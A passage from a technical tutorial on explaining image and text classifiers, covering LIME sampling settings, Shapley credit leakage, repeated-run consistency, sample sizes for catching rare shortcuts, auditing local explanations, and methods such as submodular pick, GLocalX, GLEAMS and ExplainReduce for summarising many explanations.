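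Explanations can also be stable at a very narrow width without revealing anything about the model. At a width of 0.25, the formula just given hides a patch about once in nine million draws. Nearly all of 400 samples would be copies of the original photograph, so repeated runs would agree. A width of 1 is far more informative, because the formula then keeps each patch with probability 0.73. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses nearly the same rate, keeping each superpixel with probability 0.7 in 1,200 altered versions of each image.

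Tan and colleagues also argue that LIME is not very local. An image with half its patches missing differs greatly from the original, whatever weight LIME gives it. At kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's surrogates had an R² close to zero, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a constant. Another variant of GLIME adds a little random noise to the picture instead of hiding patches, which keeps the samples close to the original and needs no fill colour. It fits better, but it measures sensitivity to small changes, and removing the snow to test whether the classifier needs it would be a large change.

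In a small test with ten participants per task, people rated GLIME's explanations higher than LIME's, at 3.37 versus 2.96 out of 5 for correct predictions and 3.42 versus 2.33 for wrong ones. For the correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition. That is a poor standard for finding shortcuts, because a faithful explanation of the husky classifier should look wrong to anyone who expects the classifier to respond to animals.

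### Credit for features the model did not use

Amoukou and Brunel show that even exact Shapley values can credit a feature that has no effect on the prediction being explained, so taking more samples does not fix every fault. Their model has six independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. It returns X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or less, and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is positive.

When X₆ is negative, changing X₃ does not affect the output, but X₃ still gets a Shapley value of a quarter of its own value, compared with three quarters for X₁. This is because the Shapley value averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, including those where X₃ comes before X₆. In those orders, X₆ is not yet known when X₃ is added, so the model might still use X₃, and X₃ shifts the expected output. Amoukou and Brunel found that LIME also gives weight to inputs from the unused half of such a model.

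Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. Amoukou and Brunel hold that a local explanation should give no credit to a feature that neither affects the output nor is statistically related to one that does. Someone who wants to know why a prediction differs from the average prediction might accept some credit for X₃. Amoukou and Brunel's standard is safer for describing a model from its local explanations, because credit that leaks in from elsewhere makes different kinds of input look alike.

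In their benchmark on this model, the top two features ranked by Shapley values included only 41% of the truly active ones, and the top two ranked by LIME included 53%. A global ranking that ignored the individual input reached 50%. The Shapley figure is surprisingly low, because exact values should find about 80% with shares of three quarters and one quarter. The benchmark therefore probably overstates the problem.

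Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, works with regions instead of single inputs. It measures how much worse each example's prediction becomes without each feature, groups examples with similar results, and averages within each group. It found 97% of the active features on this model and 67% on one with more complicated interactions. It depends on finding the right groups, and they give a case where the basic version fails to find them. If the output is X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when it is negative, the squared errors are the same on both sides, so the two regions merge unless the method also records the sign. They tested R-LOCO on synthetic data and tables, so its value for photographs is unknown.

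### Checking an explanation by repeating it

A user can detect instability without knowing anything about the model's interior. The procedure is to keep the photograph, the model, the superpixels and all settings fixed, run LIME again with different random seeds, and compare the results. Telnoff and colleagues summarise R runs by their average agreement,

consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × sum over all pairs of runs of ρ,

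where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two runs rank the components identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Ten runs give 45 pairs. Their results for the document classifier show how much the choice of components affects this figure:

| Components | Consistency | Surrogate's fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels (Quickshift) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| Superpixels (SLIC) | 0.792 | 0.218 |
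| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that components suited to documents make explanations more stable and faithful. The number of components probably accounts for part of the effect. The most consistent option was a plain grid of 16 squares that ignores the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made explanations less consistent than SLIC did. Using fewer components reduces sampling noise. Ten components have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a user can query all of them and eliminate the noise, while 20 components have more than a million.

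An average over all components can also understate how reliable an explanation is for one of them. If the snow ranks first in all ten runs and the order of the other patches varies, the explanation is reliable for the snow but not for the rest. Anyone looking for a shortcut should therefore check the rank and sign of the suspected component separately. If either varies between runs, the usual next step is to increase the number of samples until both settle.

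Repeated runs reveal only the noise from sampling, so they can all give the same answer even when it depends on an arbitrary setting. Amoukou and Brunel trained a model on 800 German credit records and explained its predictions for 200 others, then halved the kernel width and explained them again. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so evidence for an outcome became evidence against it. A user whose explanation highlights snow should also change the kernel width, the fill colour and the segmentation, and check whether the explanation still highlights it.

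## Choosing which inputs to explain and how many

A summary built from local explanations describes the model only on the kind of inputs sampled. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) defines a global explanation as the average of local explanations over a distribution of inputs. If the distribution changes, the global explanation can change even though the model stays the same.

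### The population behind the sample

Suppose that a classifier is a pure snow detector, which outputs "wolf" whenever a photograph contains snow. A developer could explain 100 of its predictions from any of the following populations, all with invented numbers:

| Source of the 100 photographs | Wolf on snow | Wolf without snow | Husky on snow | Husky without snow | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
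| Training data | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Held-out data | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| Deployment data, in summer | 2 | 48 | 2 | 48 | 50% |
| Errors on held-out data | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Balanced by animal and snow | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

**Training data** are usually the most plentiful, and they must contain any shortcut the model learned. But a model can memorise individual training examples, and explanations of those may show behaviour that never recurs on new inputs.

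**Held-out data** avoid this problem. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) compared training data with held-out data for plots that show how a model's average output changes with one feature. Held-out data are cleaner in theory, but in the simulations the bias from training data was negligible, and the larger size of the training set mattered more. However, the study measured error against the true relationship in the simulated data, and a description of a model should be judged against the model. It also did not test averaged LIME explanations. *AICO* (2025), a method for testing whether a feature matters to a model, uses only held-out data and treats the trained model as fixed, which suits describing one particular model.

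Held-out data are useful for finding shortcuts because they share the training data's accidental regularities. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this in a simulation with ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, while in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They trained pairs of random forests with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. A simulated user saw explanations of validation inputs only and chose the forest that relied less on the artificial features. This user picked the better forest more often with LIME explanations than with explanations from a simpler method that removes one feature at a time. However, the simulated user already knew which features to distrust, which a real user would have to work out.

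**Deployment data** show what the model does for the people who use it. LIME needs no true labels, so a developer can explain these inputs as soon as they arrive. But a shortcut may be rare in these inputs. For example, only 4 of the 100 summer photographs contain snow. Web pages seldom carry newsgroup headers, so explanations of the newsgroup classifier's outputs on web pages would rarely include "Posting", its best-known shortcut, even if they described its behaviour there correctly.

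**Errors** are the cases where the learned concept and the intended concept give different answers, so every photograph in the errors row contradicts the description "wolf detector". Finding errors requires true labels, and a shortcut that always gives the right answer produces no errors, as in the training row. Errors also include wrongly labelled and blurred photographs, and they don't represent the model's ordinary behaviour well.

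**Balanced samples** include enough examples of rare groups to examine. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 contains one fraud on average, while a sample balanced by class contains 50. Balancing by a suspected feature as well ensures that the sample includes all four combinations of animal and snow, but this requires someone to suspect beforehand that snow matters. To estimate the average for the original population, a developer can weight each group's average by its true share. For the held-out photographs, these shares are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45.

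### When every sampled wolf stands on snow

Predictions for photographs like those in the training row cannot distinguish a wolf detector from a snow detector, however many there are.

LIME can distinguish a wolf detector from a snow detector using a single photograph of a wolf on snow, because it creates inputs that the collection lacks. When it hides the snow and leaves the wolf visible, a snow detector's output should fall, while a wolf detector's should hardly change. In the earlier two-component example, hiding the snow lowered the probability of "wolf" far more than hiding the face did.

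LIME's evidence comes from photographs with patches hidden, so it depends on the fill colour and on how the classifier responds to pictures unlike any in its training data. Hiding patches only removes what a photograph already contains, so LIME cannot highlight snow if no sampled photograph contains it. For the same reason, LIME cannot reveal some shortcuts from any ordinary sample of photographs.

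### The chance of missing a rare strategy

Models can use different strategies for different inputs, such as going by snow when there is some and by fur colour otherwise. If a share p of inputs triggers a strategy, one random input misses it with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent random inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

To keep the risk of missing a strategy below r, the number of randomly sampled inputs, n, must exceed ln(r) / ln(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that trigger the strategy. If 2% of inputs trigger it, the risk is 13% with 100 inputs and falls below 5% with 149.

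| Share of inputs that trigger the strategy | Chance that 10 inputs miss it | Chance that 100 inputs miss it | Inputs needed for a risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

For rare strategies, the last column is close to 3/p. The formula assumes independent draws, so 149 frames from a few videos are much more likely to miss a strategy than 149 unrelated photographs.

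A better choice of population can help more than a larger sample. Suppose the strategy affects 2% of all inputs, all of them in one class that makes up a tenth of the inputs. A fifth of that class then triggers the strategy, so a sample with 50 random inputs from the class misses it with probability 0.8^50, or about 0.001%. Sampling from the model's errors can help in the same way. If the model is wrong on 6% of all inputs and on half of those that trigger the strategy, one error in six is on an input that triggers it, and 17 randomly chosen errors bring the probability of missing it below 5%.

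A reader may not notice a strategy even when the sample includes it. At p = 2%, a sample of 149 contains three examples on average and has a 15% chance of containing exactly one. In the husky experiment, two of the 27 students did not name snow even after seeing ten explained predictions from a classifier that always relied on snow.

If a reader recognises each example with probability q, the chance of missing the strategy rises to (1 − pq)^n. With q = 0.5, the chance is 22% for 149 inputs and falls below 5% at 299. These figures are optimistic, because a reader who overlooks a pattern once is likely to overlook it again. If the reader needs to see five examples before the pattern becomes clear, the sample needs 456 inputs to have a 95% chance of containing them.

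### The error of an average

Some summaries average the attributions instead of asking someone to read them. The standard error of an average, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the attributions and n is the number of inputs.

In an invented example, LIME runs once on each of 100 photographs, and snow gets an average attribution of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.50. The standard error is 0.50/10 = 0.05, so a 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.20 to 0.40. Halving the standard error takes four times as many photographs. Baniecki and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 100 inputs for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%. This fits cases where the standard deviation is about as large as the average.

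The 0.50 combines two kinds of variation. Photographs differ in how much the snow matters, and LIME's random choice of patches adds noise to each explanation. Repeating LIME on the same photographs measures the noise separately. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.30, the differences between photographs account for the remaining 0.40, because 0.30² + 0.40² = 0.50². With r runs per photograph, the standard error is

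√( (0.40² + 0.30²/r) / n ).

With 1,000 runs, explaining 100 photographs ten times each gives an error of 0.041, while explaining 1,000 photographs once each gives 0.016. Using more photographs therefore makes an average more accurate than repeating runs does. Repeated runs matter more to someone who reads individual explanations, since averaging over photographs does not make any single explanation more reliable.

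Explaining more photographs does not remove an error that all the explanations share, such as the effect of a bad fill colour. Baniecki and colleagues point out that methods like SHAP also draw a second sample, the background data, whose values stand in for absent features. If every explanation uses the same background sample, the peculiarities of that sample remain in the average however many inputs the developer explains.

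One proposed method replaces random samples with smaller ones that an algorithm selects to closely match the full dataset's distribution. Across four explanation methods and more than 50 datasets, this often gave the same error with two to three times fewer model evaluations. But a sample large enough to estimate an average can still be too small to reveal strategies the classifier rarely uses. If snow had an attribution of 0.90 on 2% of photographs and zero on the rest, it would add only 0.018 to the average, well below the standard error of 0.05 in the example.

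### Too few queries for one explanation

The noise in an explanation depends on how many altered inputs LIME sends to the model. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat querying the model as communication over a noisy channel. Identifying which k of d components matter requires log₂ C(d, k) bits of information, or about 22 bits for 5 important superpixels out of 60. Each query supplies limited information, so below a certain number of queries no method can reliably identify the right components.

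In a small simulation with 12 components, 2 of them important, an exhaustive search succeeded with a number of queries close to this limit. The kind of sparse regression LIME uses needed more, and ordinary regression on all components, as in KernelSHAP, needed the most.

Karakaya and Ercetin also fixed the number of queries at 300 and divided one photograph into more and more superpixels. The model was a simple formula that added up the brightness of a face, with some noise. The explanations matched the true importance well when there were far fewer than 150 superpixels, but the match worsened quickly as the number approached 150 to 300. This is a good reason to avoid very fine superpixels, but it is weaker evidence that no method could have done better, because linear regression tends to fail anyway once it has about as many unknowns as observations. The impossibility proof also assumes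 random noise, but most image classifiers always return the same output for the same input.

### Computing and reading costs

In 2016, explaining one Inception prediction took about 10 minutes, so explaining the predictions for 1,000 photographs would have taken about 167 hours. The time depended heavily on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs, so 1,000 predictions would have taken less than 50 minutes.

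Query counts are a better guide to current running times and prices than these old timings. Lindl and colleagues, writing in 2026, call 1,000 altered photographs per explanation typical, so explaining 1,000 photographs would take one million queries. If the hardware classifies an assumed 1,000 photographs per second, this takes about 17 minutes. Running LIME ten times on each photograph to check its stability raises that to nearly three hours. For a model behind a paid interface, the price per query matters more. At an assumed tenth of a cent each, one million queries would cost $1,000.

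Explanations with mathematical guarantees can require more computation or more samples. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, compute linear explanations with a fixed maximum number of features. One of their methods can prove within seconds that it has found the best such explanation for its sample on small and medium benchmarks, but not on the largest. The experiments in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) used 100 times fewer samples than the method's theory prescribes, so the sample sizes in such guarantees can be far larger than those used in practice.

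Reading explanations also takes time. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowdworkers took an average of 3.6 minutes to study ten explanations of ten words each and mark words to remove, or about 22 seconds per explanation. At that pace, 149 explanations take nearly an hour and 1,000 take six hours. Seppäläinen and colleagues note that explaining every input soon produces hundreds or thousands of explanations, so developers often reduce the set before anyone reads it.

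### Checking explanations from outside

All of this assumes that the person explaining the model can query it freely. A rejected job applicant or a consumer group may see only the decisions and explanations that a company chooses to provide, and the company could have made up the explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many explained decisions an outsider would need to see to check whether the explanations were made up.

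A local explanation can be defined as a region around an input and a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. Its local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. An auditor receives n random inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, and has to estimate how many of the explanations have a local loss above a chosen threshold γ.

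The auditor can test an explanation only on other inputs that happen to fall inside its region. The difficulty therefore depends on the locality λ, which is the probability that a random input falls inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

inputs are enough, where ε₁ is the allowed relative error in the threshold and ε₂ is the allowed error in the estimated share. They also prove that with fewer than roughly 1/λ inputs, any auditor will get the answer wrong at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. If a region contains one input in 10,000, for example, collecting ten other inputs from it takes about 100,000 cases.

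In high dimensions λ can be far smaller. In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one label on the middle sphere and the other label on the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that covers a ball around the point either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a share 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. That share is one input in 19,683 with 10 dimensions and less than one in 10^47 with 100.

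Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect LIME's regions for photographs to be extremely small too, but they base this on examples rather than measurements. Their framework also excludes Shapley values, which have no clear region. They stress that passing the audit would not be enough to make explanations trustworthy, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

The lower bound applies to an auditor who cannot choose the inputs. A developer who can draw inputs from the region and query the model on them does not have to wait for suitable cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 such queries are enough to estimate the local loss of one explanation to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The hard part is drawing realistic inputs from the region, since photographs with missing patches are not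 a random sample of real ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact bounds for the related problem of estimating the average label in each input's neighbourhood. The results apply directly to audits of anchors, which are explanations of the form "most inputs in this region get the same label". Up to logarithmic factors, the number of inputs needed is (α₁ + α₂)/ε, where ε is the allowed average squared error. Here α₁ is the size of the largest set of inputs that the possible classifiers can label in every combination, and α₂ is the size of the largest set in which each input has a neighbour with the opposite label. In both cases, no input in the set may lie in another's neighbourhood.

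These quantities are large when there are many small, separate regions, which supports the earlier negative result. A single tiny region has little effect on them, though it can make λ tiny. Bressan and colleagues also prove that if α₂ is infinite, the problem can be unsolvable even for someone who knows the classifier completely. The averages depend on how often each kind of input occurs, and access to the model does not provide that information.

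## Reducing many explanations to a few

A sample large enough to catch a rare strategy can produce hundreds of explanations, many of which repeat each other. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm called submodular pick, which chooses a few explanations that together show as many of the important features as possible. Newer methods choose or build a few simple surrogate models that can predict the classifier's outputs.

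### Submodular pick

The algorithm first explains every input in the sample, so it saves reading time but no computing time. It stores the attributions in a matrix W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the size of feature j's attribution in explanation i, without its sign, and is zero if the explanation leaves the feature out. The importance of a feature is

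I_j = √( sum over all inputs i of W_ij ).

With equal weights, a word that appears in 100 explanations is therefore ten times as important as a word that appears in one. Whether this formula ranks features correctly is a separate question, since the algorithm only uses it to decide which features are worth showing. The feature coverage of a set V of explanations is

c(V) = sum of I_j over every feature j that appears in at least one explanation in V.

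The reader sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. Finding the B explanations with the highest feature coverage is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The algorithm instead chooses greedily, repeatedly adding the explanation that raises coverage most.

Suppose a newsgroup classifier has labelled four posts, and each explanation gives two words a weight of 1. "Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. "Host" appears in two and gets 1.41, and the other words get 1 each.

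| Post | Words in its explanation | Coverage if chosen first | Added after A | Added after A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posting, Host | 3.15 | | |
| B | Posting, Re | 2.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Bible, church | 2.00 | 2.00 | |

With a budget of two, the algorithm picks A (or C, which ties with it) and then D. Together they cover 5.15 of a possible 6.15. C adds nothing after A because its explanation contains the same words.

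"Posting" occurs in three of the four explanations, but the reader now sees it only once, as with "Bible", and might conclude that the classifier relies on message headers for half the posts and on religious words for the other half. Feature coverage measures which features the reader sees, not how common they are. Printing the count beside each word, such as "Posting, 3 of 4", would fix this, and the matrix already contains the counts.

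The formula also ignores how much weight a feature has in each explanation. An explanation that gives "Posting" a tiny weight covers the word just as fully as one in which the word decides the label. Submodular pick therefore needs short explanations. If every explanation gives some weight to every feature, as can happen with a table of a dozen columns, the first explanation chosen covers everything and the remaining choices are arbitrary.

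### Why the greedy choice comes close to the best

Feature coverage has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. An explanation adds coverage only for features that the reader has not yet seen, so it never adds more to a set of explanations than to a subset of that set. In the example, B adds 2.73 when chosen first but only 1 when chosen after A.

This property limits how far the greedy choice can fall short. Let M be the coverage of the best possible set of B explanations, and G the coverage of the greedy set so far. Adding the whole best set would raise the coverage to at least M, so its B members together add at least M − G. With diminishing returns, their separate gains sum to at least their joint gain, so at least one member would add (M − G)/B on its own. The greedy choice adds at least that much. Each step closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap, and after B steps the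 coverage is at least

[ 1 − (1 − 1/B)^B ] × M.

This is 75% of the best coverage for a budget of two and 67% for a budget of five. As the budget grows, the figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below it.

The greedy choice can miss the best set. Suppose one explanation contains the words a, b and c, a second contains d, e and f, and a third contains a, b, d and e, all with weight 1. With a budget of two explanations, the algorithm picks the third first and ends with a coverage of 6.66, while the first two would give 7.66. The greedy result is 87% of the best one, well above the guaranteed 75%.

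The guarantee only compares the chosen explanations with other choices from the same sample, so it would hold even if every explanation were wrong.

### Tests with simulated and human readers

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested explanations with simulated readers, using book and DVD reviews. In one test they labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated reader had to judge whether each prediction was trustworthy using only its explanation. LIME led to better judgements than three other methods did, on both sets of reviews and for all four types of model.

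A simulation reused this rule to choose between two random forests trained on data with ten artificial features. The simulated reader marked every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations of B validation reviews, then chose the forest with fewer validation predictions that depended on the marked features. Averaged over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any other combination. Its lead over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was large when the reader saw only a few explanations.

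This test suits submodular pick unusually well. The simulated reader flags an artificial feature the first time it appears, so success depends on how many different ones the explanations show, which is close to what the algorithm maximises. A person might need to see "Posting" several times before suspecting it.

The next test used people recruited through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They had to choose between the original newsgroup classifier and the cleaned version, which was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%).

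Each person saw six posts, with six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 people and used either LIME or a simpler word-removal method to explain the predictions, and either submodular pick or random selection to choose the posts. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions. Submodular pick greatly improved their choices with both explanation methods, and LIME did better than the simpler method.

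This is good evidence that the choice of explanations matters to human readers. But choosing between two classifiers is easier than describing one. A person who notices header words in one classifier's explanations and religious words in the other's can choose correctly without knowing how often either classifier uses those words.

In the last experiment, crowdworkers repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations of ten words and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers deleted those words and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. Five new people then did the same for each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and another round produced 250. Accuracy improved on the final test, a set of web pages the workers never saw, and it improved more with submodular pick than with random choice.

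Chains of three workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random choice, or about 67 and 52 per round, out of at most 100 shown. Randomly chosen explanations repeat more words, so workers who saw them had fewer different words to judge. Submodular pick's better result may therefore come mainly from showing more different words, and it is only weak evidence that the importance formula identified the right ones.

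### Why photographs need something else

All of these tests used text, where a column of the matrix stands for the same word in every document. Photographs have no such columns. The twelfth superpixel might be snow in one photograph and an ear in another, so the two weights cannot be added together.

If every superpixel got its own column, no two photographs would share a feature. Even if ten explanations all highlighted snow, the algorithm would treat each patch as a new feature. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the importance score for images would have to measure something comparable across photographs, such as a colour histogram of each superpixel, and left the problem to future work.

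### Feature coverage and input coverage

Even for text, a reader cannot predict the classifier's output for a fifth post from the explanations of posts A and D. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) object in *GLocalX* that combined feature importances are "just a set of numbers" and cannot replace the model. A summary that can predict outputs is easier to check, because anyone can compare its predictions with the model's.

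It also makes it possible to measure input coverage. For a set S of surrogates and an error limit ε, Seppäläinen and colleagues write this as

C(S, ε) = share of inputs on which at least one surrogate in S has an error of at most ε.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the surrogate fitted around post A also reproduces the classifier's outputs for B and C, but not for D:

| Chosen explanations | Feature coverage | Input coverage |
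|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 75% |
| A and B | 67% | 75% |
| A and D | 84% | 100% |

Adding B shows the reader a new word but doesn't describe any more posts. Input coverage also restores information about prevalence, since the reader learns that A's explanation accounts for three posts and D's for one.

### An exact choice with a minimum fidelity

In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) choose surrogates by integer programming, a technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. Each local surrogate applies within a fixed distance of the input it explains. The program selects at most K surrogates to cover as many inputs as possible, and each must agree with the model on at least a share φ of the inputs it covers. Commercial software can solve this problem exactly, without a greedy approximation.

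The fidelity condition becomes a sum. For φ = 0.9, each covered input adds 0.1 if the surrogate agrees with the model and subtracts 0.9 if it disagrees, and the total must not be negative. A surrogate with nine agreements and one disagreement passes with a total of zero, while one with eight agreements and two disagreements fails with a total of −1.

The program as published has a loophole because its constraints let it leave an input within a chosen surrogate's distance uncovered. It can therefore accept the surrogate with two disagreements by not counting those two inputs, although a reader would still expect the surrogate to apply to them.

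Li and colleagues tested the method on random forests trained on medical data, including data from a study of 779 people with and without Parkinson's disease. The method covered more inputs than submodular pick at every budget they tried. On a task with five classes, it reached 90% fidelity while covering 40–50% of the data. Decision trees fitted to the whole model had about 70% fidelity but covered all of the data. On the simpler task of telling patients from healthy people, the method did not beat the trees in fidelity or coverage.

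In the five-class results, the program's 90% fidelity on half the inputs means a correct match for 45% of all inputs, compared with 70% for the trees, so the program is not better for every purpose. Its advantage is that it identifies a region where its description is reliable. Showing that the trees are worse in that region would require scoring them on the same inputs.

### Merging rules

GLocalX, the method of Setzu and colleagues, builds new explanations instead of choosing among existing ones. It starts from local rules, such as "if the applicant is unemployed and at least 25, refuse the loan", and merges them in the following steps:

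1. Compare rules by the inputs they cover. Two rules are similar if most of the inputs covered by either are covered by both.
2. Take the most similar pair. If both rules give the same label, combine them into a more general one. "At least 50 and an office clerk: refuse" and "at least 40: refuse" become "at least 40: refuse".
3. If the labels conflict, keep the rule with the higher fidelity and shrink the other to remove the overlap.
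4. Accept the merged version if it scores at least as well on a measure that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules.
5. Repeat with the merged sets of rules until no merge helps, then discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

The shrinking step can remove too much. For example, one rule might refuse applicants aged at least 25 who ask for at least 10,000, while another accepts applicants aged at least 20 who ask for more than 8,000. If the first rule has the higher fidelity, the second shrinks to cover only applicants aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. A 40-year-old asking for 9,000 met only the second rule before, and now meets neither. The finished summary gives such applicants a default label, so it always returns an answer. A report of its input coverage should therefore count only the inputs that meet an actual rule, or at least list the rest separately.

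On data about criminal defendants, Setzu's group (the authors of GLocalX) explained a random forest that predicts the risk of reoffending:

| Description of the random forest | Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 6 | 87.0% |
| Small decision tree | 30 | 88.6% |
| Rule-learning program (CPAR) | 53 | 90.8% |
| Full decision tree | 452 | 90.6% |
| All local rules, unmerged | 1,515 | 65.8% |

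Collecting all the rules without merging them gave by far the worst description (last row), because rules that are accurate near their own inputs also apply to distant inputs where they are wrong. The six merged rules scored less than four percentage points below the best description, which was almost nine times as long.

Rules can have a high fidelity score and still not make sense to a reader. As published, the six rules label men with four or more earlier offences "non-recidivous" and people with fewer than two "recidivous". But the averages printed beside the rules are 9.89 earlier offences for the "recidivous" group and 2.75 for the other, so the labels are probably swapped. A reader who looked only at the fidelity score would not notice.

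### Dividing up the input space

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) spreads sample points evenly over the whole range of possible inputs and queries the model being explained at each point. It fits a linear model to all the points and, if the fit is poor, splits the range in two along one feature. It repeats this within each part until the fit is good (an R² of at least 0.95) or too few points remain.

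For the plant model from the first section, a single split at a water level of 0.5 would give the two exact lines. The result also shows where each line applies, which LIME does not. The user can get a local explanation for any new input by looking up the part that contains it, without further queries.

GLEAMS recovered two simple artificial models of this kind perfectly, but its results on three real datasets were mixed. Visani and colleagues tested whether features with larger attributions also hurt the prediction more when they were absent, with 1 meaning the two rankings matched perfectly. Near each input, GLEAMS scored 0.77 for a neural network that predicts wine quality, ahead of LIME at 0.51 and SHAP at 0.53. For a network that predicts house prices, it scored −0.19, compared with 0.63 for LIME and 0.82 for SHAP. Visani and colleagues attribute the lower score to the larger number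 of features, which makes the model's surface more complicated, and expect more sample points to help.

Another difficulty is that evenly spread points cover an empty corner of the input space as densely as a region full of real cases. For a photograph with 150,000 input values, almost every such point would look like random noise. GLEAMS also requires continuous features, so it suits small tables of measurements and cannot detect whether a photo classifier relies on snow.

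### Five surrogates out of five hundred

ExplainReduce, the method of Seppäläinen and colleagues, returns to choosing from existing explanations, but scores them by how well they predict. It generates several hundred local surrogates, tries each on every input in the dataset, and records the errors in a matrix. A greedy algorithm then picks k of them, and each input gets whichever of the k fits it best. The main version maximises

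U(S) = λ × C(S, ε) + (1 − λ) × [ L₀ − L(S) ] / L₀,

where C is input coverage, L(S) is the average error when each input uses its best surrogate, and L₀ is the error of a baseline. The setting λ = 0.5 gives coverage and error reduction equal weight.

The two halves of the score, coverage and average error, each make up for a weakness of the other. In an invented case with four inputs, surrogate P has errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5, while surrogate Q has an error of 0.3 on all four. With ε = 0.2, P covers 75% of the inputs and Q covers none, so coverage alone would favour P. Average error alone would favour Q, at 0.3 compared with 1.325 for P. With a baseline error of 2, the combined score is 0.54 for P and 0.43 for Q, so the algorithm picks P first. If k is two, it then adds Q, which lowers the average error to 0.15.

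Both halves have diminishing returns, so the greedy choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. For the error, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the reduction in error from the baseline. If the baseline error were 1 and the best set had an error of 0.02, a greedy set with an error of 0.38 would satisfy the guarantee.

In practice, greedy choices were much closer to the optimum. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the two for choosing five surrogates from 100 LIME explanations, where finding the optimum means checking about 75 million combinations. On four datasets, the greedy algorithm for coverage alone described an average of 78–86% of the inputs within the error limit, against 80–87% for the optimum. The combined version did almost as well. When the algorithm minimised error alone, its average error was up to about twice the optimum on the inputs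 used to choose the surrogates, but at most about 20% higher than the optimum on new inputs.

Across twelve datasets, five surrogates often matched the fidelity of the full set of 500 on new inputs, and sometimes exceeded it. Using more than five brought little improvement. The researchers also tested the method on data they generated from four groups, each with its own linear formula. The method assigned most inputs to the right group and recovered formulas close to the true ones. It also worked well with a random sample of the local explanations, so a developer does not have to explain every input first.

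In the LIME test, between one in seven and one in five inputs still fall outside the error limit, ε. A reported coverage means little without the value of ε, because a high enough limit lets any summary cover every input. By default, the researchers set ε at the 30th percentile of the original model's training errors.

### ExplainReduce compared with submodular pick

Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared their method, ExplainReduce, with submodular pick, GLocalX and the integer program. ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick in fidelity and input coverage on every dataset where they compared the two. GLocalX did slightly better on one dataset. ExplainReduce and submodular pick both finished in seconds, while GLocalX and the integer program took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

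Submodular pick was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is not designed to predict outputs. The result is a good reason to prefer ExplainReduce for imitating a model, but it doesn't show which method helps people find shortcuts. The researchers did not repeat the newsgroup experiments with human readers.

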